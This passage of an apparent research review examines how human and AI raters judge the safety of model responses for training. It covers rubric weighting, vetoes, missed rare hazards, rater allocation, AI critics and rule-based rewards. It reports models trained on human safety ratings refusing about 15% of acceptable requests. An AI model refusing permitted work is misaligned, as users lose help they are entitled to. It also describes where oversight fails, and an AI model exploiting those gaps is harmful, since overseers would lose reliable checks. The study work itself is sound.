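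*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) applies request-specific rubrics to safety. Reviewers checked that each rubric covered the harmful behaviour in the request and drew a clear boundary between harmful and permitted answers. Three experts then labelled the responses as safe or unsafe without seeing the rubric. Keeping their labels independent of the rubric is sensible for testing automated graders, but it means the study doesn't show whether the rubric would have helped the experts notice more.

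### One safety item among twenty

Even when a rater notices the hazard and records it, the total score may hide it. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria worth one point each. The friendly canning advice fails only the safety criterion and scores 19. The stiff but safe response fails two style criteria, say warmth and formatting, and scores 18. The dangerous response ranks higher, although the rater judged every criterion correctly.

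A heavier weight on safety can fix this particular case. If the safety item is worth w points and the safe response fails k style items, the scores are:

unsafe response: 19

safe response: 19 − k + w

The safe response wins only if w is greater than k. A weight of 3 would be enough here, giving the safe response 20 points and the other response 19. But if the safe response failed four style items, it would lose again. The safety item has to be worth more than the other 19 items combined to guarantee that they can never outweigh a safety failure.

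Developers can change this balance without meaning to. Suppose they split "pleasant tone" into "warm", "encouraging", "conversational" and "engaging". A stiff response will probably fail all four and lose four points instead of one, which makes the total more sensitive to tone.

*HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice about privacy, safety and security, uses an additive rubric. Researchers wrote factual criteria for each question and a common set for delivery, such as tone, simplicity and relevance. A response earns points for doing good things and avoiding bad ones, and its score is the share of available points it earns. How much one dangerous omission lowers the score therefore depends on how many points the researchers assigned to it and how many are available in total.

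Adding criteria can make a rubric score less informative, even when none of them is about style. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with a business's conversion rate, which is how often conversations ended in the outcome the business wanted. Some criteria barely predicted that outcome, and including them made the total score a worse predictor than the useful criteria alone. They also cite work showing that simply adding up scores ignores how criteria depend on each other. For example, clear instructions for storing jarred food normally deserve a point, but they have no value if the food is poisonous.

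### What a veto gains and what it costs

A veto criterion solves the dilution problem by rejecting any response that fails it, whatever its other scores. In the example, the friendly advice is rejected despite its 19 points, and the safe response wins with 18. The developer no longer has to choose a weight or consider the number of style items.

The veto stops other qualities from outweighing a hazard, but only if the rater notices the hazard and records it. If she ticks "safe" because she skimmed or because she likes the response, the friendly advice scores 20 and wins easily.

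A veto also makes mistakes in the other direction more serious. On the additive form, a rater who wrongly fails a safe response takes away one point out of 20. With a veto, she throws the response out. Because hazards are rare, even a fairly accurate rater can raise more false vetoes than true ones. Take 1,000 responses, of which 2% are dangerous, and a rater who catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly vetoes 5% of the safe ones:

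true vetoes: 20 × 0.80 = 16

false vetoes: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Three-quarters of her 65 vetoes are wrong, even though she wrongly vetoes only 5% of safe responses. If that rate were 1%, she would make about ten false vetoes, and most of her vetoes would be right. Reducing false alarms therefore matters a lot here.

False vetoes also add to the pressure on a model to refuse, because raters are most likely to veto a response by mistake when it discusses a risky subject in detail, and they seldom veto a refusal.

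Multiple veto criteria make this worse. The 14 checks for harm in BeaverTails work like 14 vetoes on the safety label. If a rater wrongly failed 1% of safe answers on each check, and the mistakes were independent, about 13% of safe answers would fail at least one. In reality the mistakes would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but it would still grow with the number of checks. This is a reason to reserve vetoes for a few serious harms and let milder concerns count as ordinary points.

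Some related evidence comes from essay scoring. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) counted one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. They found that cautious rules like this tended to lower agreement between people and AI graders. The rule can't rank the many pairs in which each essay is better on a different criterion.

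A veto could send a response to an expert instead of rejecting it immediately. With the numbers above, the expert would check 65 of every 1,000 responses. At five minutes each, this would take about five and a half hours and keep most of the 49 safe responses from being rejected. It wouldn't catch the four dangerous responses that the rater passed.

### Whole responses or separate scores

If long rubrics cause this many problems, developers might do better to just ask raters which response is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful recent comparison of the two methods. It uses 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a court order, from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions varied six attributes together,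 including depth, precision and completeness. The researchers could then compare the ratings with the intended order, which did not depend on either method.

The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three responses on an expert-written rubric or compared the same three in pairs, with no ties allowed. The rubrics awarded points for good features and deducted them for faults such as invented facts. Altogether they gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

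Pairwise judgements favoured the response of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores, with ties counting as half. They were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes compared with 4.73 minutes per rubric score. The difference looked much larger when the researchers combined the lawyers' judgements on each task. The resulting order correlated with the intended order at 0.908 for pairwise judgements and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If each choice is right two-thirds of the time, combining a couple of dozen choices usually gives the right order. Combining more rubric scores makes the result more precise, but doesn't help if the rubric measures something other than the intended quality.

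The rubrics mostly failed to distinguish the responses. When the researchers compared scores on individual criteria that award points, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better response won only slightly more often than it lost. Between excellent and intermediate responses, for example, the better one scored higher in 14.1% of all comparisons and lower in 10.5%. Removing the deductions made little difference. In a sample of five rubrics, most items were about completeness, so a response that included all the expected points could earn full marks whether it explained them brilliantly or adequately.

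A large part of the pairwise advantage may come from length. The response intended to be better was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer response would have scored almost perfectly. To test this, the researchers had the weaker response rewritten to be longer than the excellent one and showed 300 of these pairs to lawyers who had judged the originals. The excellent response won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% of the original ones.

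The researchers assume that being longer helps the excellent response as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 43% to 94%. Without the length effect, the excellent response would win about 57% of the time. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, because a longer legal analysis often covers more. But lawyers preferred the longer response even when it was meant to be worse, which suggests that many of them were partly judging by length.

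The speed of the pairwise judgements is further evidence of this. A lawyer working at the median pace spent under six minutes on all three comparisons for a task, and half the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more. She could hardly have read three such documents closely, let alone checked them against the attached contracts and court filings.

Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI graders, and all of them did better with pairwise judgements. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the better response 89.0% of the time in pairs, but its rubric scores favoured the better response only 46.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 59.9% and 42.7%. GPT-5.4's scores show how adding and deducting points can produce the wrong ranking. It awarded intermediate, good and excellent responses an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, in the correct order, but it also deducted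 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, so the excellent responses had the lowest total. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of tasks, compared with 37% with them. The AI graders' pairwise results could also reflect response length, because the length test used only human raters.

These results don't measure safety. The lawyers judged legal quality, and each response was meant to be uniformly excellent, good or intermediate. An overall impression suits such responses because any part gives some indication of the whole. But a dangerous response may be excellent except for one sentence, and an impression formed from the rest would be misleading. The researchers also tested responses that could be strong in some respects and weak in others, and pairwise judgements kept their advantage. However, GPT-5.4 made those judgements, and the weaknesses weren't hazards. If raters giving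 preference feedback are drawn to length as they were here, the long, well-organised canning advice will have an unearned advantage over the short, safe response.

Other comparisons give mixed results. Huynh and colleagues measured how well AI graders agreed with people on student essays, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when both rank the essays identically. On one essay topic, GPT-4o reached 0.437 for an overall score and between 0.472 and 0.554 for separate criteria with an improved prompt. A Llama model did slightly better on the overall score (0.576) than on any separate criterion. Examples and added context in the rubric tended to raise agreement, while complexity tended to lower it. Only the AI graders were given the revised rubrics, so the study didn't test how people would respond to them.

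A pairwise choice gives a single preference, while a rubric can show why a response lost. Yang and colleagues suggest letting raters read the rubric as guidance and then make an overall comparison. For safety, a form could add one question about hazards to that comparison. This would keep the form short, draw raters' attention to danger, and keep the safety answer separate from the total score.

### An experiment that would settle the question

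A test with planted hazards, like the one that could compare overall and separate questions, could also compare rubrics. Experts would put the hazard in the more appealing response of a pair, and other pairs would contain a harmless version of that response. Researchers would randomly assign raters to one of five forms:

- an overall choice with no mention of safety
- an overall choice with an instruction to look for hazards
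- five criteria, including safety
- twenty criteria, including safety
- twenty criteria, with nothing about safety

Half of the raters on each form would get the same total time for every pair, and half would get extra time for each criterion. If raters caught fewer hazards with the twenty-item form than with the five-item form only when total time was fixed, lack of time would be the cause. If they caught fewer even with extra time, the halo effect or fatigue would be a more likely cause. Comparing the last form with the first would show whether a detailed list makes raters neglect what it leaves out.

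Researchers should record both whether raters flagged the hazard and which response won. If raters with twenty items flagged as many hazards as the others but the dangerous response still had the higher total, the scoring rule would be at fault, and a veto would help. The harmless versions would show how often raters raise false alarms, and therefore how often a veto would wrongly reject a harmless response. Asking raters about the dangerous sentence afterwards would show whether they missed it or couldn't verify it.

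The study would need to be larger than the one on software reviewers. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points, such as 45% versus 55% of hazards caught, takes about 400 independent judgements of hazardous pairs in each group. Five forms and two time limits make ten groups, so the study would need roughly 4,000 judgements, plus those of the harmless pairs. At two to five minutes each, the rating would take a few hundred hours, a modest expense for a company that already buys preference data in weekly batches.

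## Choosing which responses to rate and how many raters each gets

Raters judge only the prompts and responses that someone has already chosen for them. If both responses to the question about green beans recommend boiling the jars, a rater can prefer the friendlier or clearer one, but her choice can't count against boiling. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, and a fault they share doesn't change that difference.

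### Pairs with no safety difference

Suppose a share q of a model's responses to a prompt contain a hazard, and the developer draws two at random. The chance that exactly one of them is hazardous is:

2q(1 − q)

If q is 2%, only about 4% of pairs differ in safety. That share peaks at half when q is 50% and falls to zero when the model always makes the mistake. Even the most careful raters therefore cannot correct a model that recommends boiling every time.

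Drawing more responses helps with rare mistakes. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine at once. If q is 2%, the chance that nine responses include both a hazardous one and a safe one is about 17%. If the model always makes the mistake, at least one response has to come from another source, such as a different model or a person who corrects the advice. A safe response from a stronger model will probably also be better written, and the reward model may learn to reward the writing. Changing only the dangerous sentence avoids this. A developer could also let raters mark both responses as unsafe, which records the problem but gives the reward model no better response to learn from.

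The choice of prompts matters too, because a request for a birthday poem gives a model little opportunity to do harm. Sparrow's developers had people try to make the model break its rules. It is cheaper to pick difficult prompts from an existing collection. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to estimate how likely each prompt was to be harmful, and gave people only the prompts it put between 35% and 65%. The original dataset marked 70.1% of these prompts as "adversarial". People's labels matched the original labels on only 72% of the prompts, so the method found cases that needed human judgement. But a classifier can also be confidently wrong. A polite question about canning beans would probably get a very low estimate and never reach a rater.

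### Why people miss rare hazards

Most responses may be harmless even when the prompts are risky, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that an image contained none. Researchers have since found the effect with letters, driving hazards, luggage and mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

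Psychologists describe such mistakes with two numbers, where H is the share of targets a person catches, F is the share of harmless items she wrongly reports, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well a rater can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion measures how reluctant she is to report one. Someone who catches 80% of hazards with 10% false alarms has the same sensitivity as someone who catches 60% with 3% false alarms, but the second person is more reluctant to report. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that the rarity of targets mainly changes the criterion. This suggests that organisers can recover some of the misses, but may have to accept more false alarms.

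Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each rater independently catches a hazard with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability:

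p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When each rater has less than a 50% chance of catching a hazard, a majority vote of independent raters catches it less often than a single rater would. If each rater catches a hazard 30% of the time, a majority vote misses it 78% of the time with three raters and 87% of the time with seven. If one report is enough to flag a response, three raters catch the hazard 66% of the time. But if each rater also raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless responses, the three together wrongly flag 14% of them.

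How rare each hazard is may also matter. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater who often sees dangerous drug advice could still miss unsafe canning advice if it rarely appears.

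### From pictures to text

The closest evidence on reading comes from *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018). Participants did a simulated office job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each participant at that rate received only three attacks.

No published experiment appears to have varied the frequency of hazards in content moderation or in the review of AI output. People reviewing AI output do miss many errors, though. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. These results don't show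 whether people missed the errors because errors were rare.

Text may well differ from pictures, because most people recognise a hammer when they see one, but a rater can read the boiling step carefully and not know that it is dangerous. A lack of expertise may even reverse the effect. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts showed the usual pattern, but novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare.

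According to Caruso and colleagues, people who sort images without learning whether they were right sometimes broaden a category as clear examples become rarer. Raters seldom get feedback on ordinary items, so if serious manipulation became rare, they might start counting mild persuasion as manipulation. However, the students who sorted blood cells had no feedback in the main experiment and still missed cancerous cells more often when those cells were rare, possibly because the researchers had told them how rare the cells were.

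Giving up early seems the part most likely to apply to text, because someone reading a long response can also stop before the end if they have found nothing. It is harder to predict whether raters would be more or less willing to call a doubtful sentence dangerous when dangerous sentences are rare.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews visual search experiments in which making people wait before they answered, or showing them which areas they hadn't looked at, failed to remove the effect. A minimum reading time for each response might therefore achieve little.

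### Oversampling risky prompts

A developer can make hazards less rare by drawing more of the sample from risky prompts. Pinterest does something similar to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a sampling weight:

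number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives low-scoring items some chance of selection in case the risk score is wrong. When Pinterest calculates its estimate, it weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which corrects for deliberately selecting high-scoring items more often.

This correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 10% of prompts are risky, and a developer takes half of a sample of 1,000 from them. To represent real use, each risky item must count 0.2 times and every other item 1.8 times. The effective sample size is:

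(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,640 ≈ 610

The 1,000 items are therefore about as informative about overall use as 610 items drawn at random.

If a developer trains the reward model without the correction, half of its examples come from risky prompts, which could make the trained model too wary of ordinary ones. Applying the correction gives the rare hazards little influence again. A developer can apply a partial correction, but should test the result on a sample that resembles real use.

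False alarms also distort estimates of how common a hazard is. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest roughly doubles the estimate. Pinterest labels content with a language model and adjusts the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of violations it catches above a minimum.

### Adding known hazards

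Known-answer items can make checking worth a rater's time, but they also change how often she encounters a hazard. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, people searched for target letters that appeared in a minority of displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a target, people found 75.6% of the ordinary targets, up from 68.0%, with no significant change in false alarms.

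The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, people searched for both T and O, and when all the added displays contained one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Planting known hazards about drug doses might therefore not help raters notice dangerous canning advice. Developers also can't plant examples of a danger nobody has thought of.

Added hazards also take up ratings that could have gone to new responses. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using observers' time. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used for extra images with known targets, which raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. With imitation tumours, the extra images increased both correct detections and false alarms, but there was no convincing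 evidence that observers became better at telling images with tumours from those without. With only seven pairs of initial observers, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

Epping and colleagues ran a larger test with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. When they also made up 20% of the known-answer images, people who answered yes or no missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. Raising the share in the known-answer images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. With the 20% share, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the errors carried over to image classifiers trained on those answers, which missed 24%.

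Asking for probabilities allowed a better correction. If people underestimate rare dangers in a consistent way, organisers can use the known answers to adjust a stated probability p to a new value f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

For example, with α = 1 and β = 1.5, an estimate of 30% becomes 66%. Epping and colleagues adjusted each person's estimates this way, averaged nine of them, and then adjusted the average. This reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Raters could similarly estimate how likely a response is to be dangerous. But the method helps less when raters barely suspect a problem. If they give the boiling advice a 2% chance of being dangerous, the same adjustment raises it only to 8%.

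### A quick first pass and a closer second look

A quick first pass lets the developer save careful reading for the responses that seem to need it. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024), a Google study that used 50,000 online comments, considers having a language model help content moderators by removing harmless items from their queue, escalating likely violations, or pointing out important context.

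If only flagged responses get a second look, reviewers never see the hazards that the first pass misses. If the first pass catches 80% of hazards and reviewers catch 80% of those, the system finds only 64%. Keeping some ordinary review of the unflagged responses is safer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for errors in US food assistance payments. When AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that met their target fell from 21 to 17 with review of flagged cases only, and from 27 to 25 when the other cases also got ordinary review.

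But a good filter also makes hazards rarer among the responses it leaves. As automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". Mixing flagged and unflagged responses in the same queue would keep raters from learning that one queue is nearly always safe.

Raters could also mark the riskiest sentence in every response for someone else to judge. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. The effect returned when other researchers asked the same person to decide whether the chosen item was a target. Splitting the two steps between two people might help, but the second person would still have to read a sentence from every response, and most of those sentences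 would be harmless.

### Experts and "cannot tell"

An expert may be able to verify a claim that a rater doesn't have the knowledge to check. Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria brings in a third radiologist when the first two disagree, and a developer could similarly send responses to a specialist when two raters disagree. But the specialist wouldn't see hazards that both raters overlook. If each rater independently catches a hazard 30% of the time, both miss it 49% of the time.

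Choosing responses for expert review by their content avoids this. A developer could send a food scientist every response that gives a canning time, whatever the raters thought of it. The expert would spend most of her time confirming correct advice, which is expensive. She would also be looking for rare errors, and the low-prevalence effect occurs even in trained searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners.

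Raters can help sort items if the form lets them skip an item or answer "cannot tell". Ferrao and colleagues offered "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" alongside two confident answers, but merged the four into safe and harmful before training, so the training labels did not record the raters' doubt. It seems better to send uncertain items to an expert than to drop them. The main drawback is that raters who are paid per item may use "cannot tell" to avoid slow work. Organisers can check for this by including some items with known answers that a careful rater could find with a quick search.

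### More items or more raters

With a fixed budget, each extra rating of one response means one fewer for another. Google researchers studied this trade-off with a simulator based on datasets of people's judgements about toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably they could tell two AI models apart with each combination.

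Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. Whether to add items or raters depends on the purpose. Adding items helps more when a developer wants to know how often a model matches the majority verdict, while adding raters is better for capturing the full range of opinion. The underlying paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

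*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a different conclusion for ranking AI systems. Rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each. The studies used different measures and tasks, so both results could be right.

Neither study was about training data or rare hazards. With 1,000 ratings and ten raters per item, a developer can cover 100 items. If 2% of items are hazardous, that sample contains two hazardous items on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The developer may therefore measure disagreement among raters well but learn very little about rare hazards.

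### Spending 10,000 ratings

Giving extra raters only to suspicious items is a compromise. The following example uses invented numbers and these assumptions:

- In 2% of pairs, one response contains a hazard. It is always the more appealing response, so a missed hazard becomes a preference for dangerous advice.
- Each rater notices a given hazard 40% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless pairs. Raters' mistakes are independent, and these rates are the same under every plan.
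- An automatic classifier flags 10% of pairs, including 80% of the hazardous ones.
- Every rating costs the same. The pairs and the classifier are free.
- Experts correctly judge every pair that raters report, and their time comes from a separate budget. One report is enough when a pair has one or two raters. When it has eleven, two raters must report it.

A uniform plan assigns two raters to each of 5,000 pairs, 100 of which are hazardous. If each rater independently has a 40% chance of noticing a hazard, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so the raters find 64 of the 100 hazardous pairs on average.

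The targeted plan uses the same 5,000 pairs. The classifier flags 500 of them, 80 hazardous and 420 harmless. The other 4,500 get one rater each, which leaves 5,500 ratings, or eleven for each flagged pair. The chance that at least two of eleven raters notice a hazard is:

1 − 0.6¹¹ − 11 × 0.4 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

Raters therefore find about 78 of the 80 flagged hazards and 8 of the 20 unflagged ones. The table also includes a uniform plan that spreads the ratings over twice as many pairs.

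| Plan | Hazards found | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater for each of 10,000 pairs | 80 of 200 | 120 | 490 |
| Two raters for each of 5,000 pairs | 64 of 100 | 36 | 478 |
| Eleven raters for flagged pairs, one for the rest | 86 of 100 | 14 | 267 |

If experts spend five minutes on each reported pair, the targeted plan also needs less of their time than the two-rater plan, about 29 hours instead of 45.

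The targeted plan's advantage depends on what share of the hazards the classifier catches. If the classifier still flags 500 pairs but catches only 42% of the hazards, the targeted plan finds no more hazards than the two-rater plan.

The low-prevalence effect could help or hurt, depending on how the developer queues the pairs. If the same raters see flagged and unflagged pairs in a mixed queue, 9% of the pairs they judge contain a hazard, compared with 2% under the uniform plans. If the developer separates the queues, only 0.4% of the unflagged pairs are hazardous, and raters may notice fewer than 40% of those hazards.

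The most doubtful assumption is that raters miss hazards independently. Suppose every rater recognises the same 40% of hazards and no rater recognises the other 60%, for example because none of them knows enough about botulism. If the classifier flags both kinds equally often, raters find 40 hazards under either the two-rater plan or the targeted plan. The extra ratings on flagged pairs then add nothing, and the developer would do better to send those pairs straight to an expert.

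## Using AI critics and AI graders

Experts are expensive, but an AI model can check a canning time for almost nothing. Developers use such models either as critics, which list possible faults in a response for a human rater to consider, or as graders, which replace the rater. A critic may help a rater notice or verify a hazard, but the rater may also rely on it too much. With a grader, the important human judgements are in the rules it applies.

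### Critics that point out possible flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model to criticise summaries, then had raters look for flaws in summaries of long passages. Some raters also saw up to eight of the model's criticisms and could adopt any of them with a click.

Raters with help from an AI critic found about 50% more flaws. To check whether they were simply accepting bad suggestions, the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters. The help also lowered the average score for model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, which matters because the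 reward model usually receives only the score.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family.

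CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than contractors paid to review the code, who took a median of about 50 minutes per example. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They didn't catch more bugs than CriticGPT, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

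The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases reported a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, some of which a second rater would have marked down anyway. Raters may also have accepted some problems that the critic had invented.

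### Showing evidence or a verdict

More recent work suggests that the evidence behind a critic's verdict can be more useful than the verdict itself. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people on Prolific whether individual sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. But the raters did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident (71.3% vs. 60.5%). Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

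The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't reduce it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% where the AI was right. But where the AI was wrong, it made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters, so overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

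Combining the AI with raters who saw quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because these raters worked later than the unaided ones and could have taken part before. In an even later round, individual unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences.

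Every rater in this study knew which sentence to check. The results are therefore good evidence about using AI to help someone who can't verify a claim, but they don't show whether it helps people notice a doubtful sentence in a long response.

### Where the critic is silent

A critic can also change which parts of a response people examine. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs containing planted faults in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Some started from scratch, and others from a ChatGPT review that mentioned 42% of the planted faults on average. Both groups reported a median of 50% of the planted faults in their final reviews. Developers given the AI review kept 89% of the issues it raised, focused on the lines it flagged, and found hardly any other planted faults.

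Suppose a critic mentions a share c of the faults, the reviewer accepts all of those, and she finds a share s of the rest. Together they catch:

c + (1 − c)s

If c is 0.42 and she finds half of the remaining faults, as she would working alone, the total is 71%. A total of 50% means she finds only about 14% of the remaining faults. This estimate is rough, because it mixes an average with a median and the faults ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people searched less where the AI had raised no issue.

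The AI review didn't save time either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes in industry, in which developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to close each change. Tufano and colleagues had only 24 reviews per condition. They also used GPT-4, and a current critic would probably find more faults. Code it didn't flag would then be more likely to be sound, but reviewers would also have more reason to stop looking. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on people comparing chatbot responses.

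If an AI critic doesn't point out an omission, that is especially weak evidence that nothing is missing from the response. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that AI graders of clinical notes are worse at detecting omissions than false statements. The physicians in a study it cites missed both about equally often. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including more votes and reworded instructions, but none made the graders detect omissions reliably. A critic of the friendly canning advice might correct the size of the gap under the lid without mentioning that the advice leaves out the pressure canner.

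Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after a person has finished their own. A rater could record a choice, read the criticisms and then revise the choice, and the developer would keep both answers. This takes longer, but Jain and colleagues cite evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI. Developers could also include known-answer items with a hazard that the critic doesn't mention. If raters catch fewer of these hazards with the critic than without it, they are treating the lack of a criticism as a sign that the response is safe.

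### Replacing raters with written rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards replace most human safety ratings with an AI grader. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a procedure with five main steps:

1. Researchers decide which requests the model should answer and how it should refuse the others. A request for criminal advice gets a brief refusal, for example, while someone asking about methods of self-harm gets a more sympathetic one.
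2. They turn this policy into propositions, which are statements about a response that are either true or false. Examples are "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". Rules specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request.
3. An AI grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. To adjust the grader's instructions, the researchers labelled 518 responses by hand. The largest grader judged about 94% of the propositions correctly.
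4. A language model writes four responses to each request, with deliberately different levels of quality. Since the correct order is known, a program can fit a weight for each proposition.
5. During reinforcement learning, the weighted probabilities are added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The total reward is:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here φᵢ is mainly the probability that proposition i is true, and wᵢ is its weight. Some φᵢ instead give the probability that the whole response is, say, ideal. The program chooses weights that keep this penalty as small as possible across pairs of responses:

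max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The penalty is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a scolding refusal 1.2 points and a plain refusal 1.0. The grader puts the probability of judgmental language at 0.9 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If that probability has a weight of −2, the totals become −0.6 and 0.9, and the plain refusal leads by 1.5 points.

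Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety ratings. Team members judged the responses without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training data | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

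F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low if either one is low. The rule-based model's higher score, 97.1 against 91.7, reflects a better balance between them and doesn't mean that it was safer. The model trained on human ratings produced no unsafe content in this test, but refused about 15% of acceptable requests. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse than unnecessary refusals might still prefer the model trained on human ratings.

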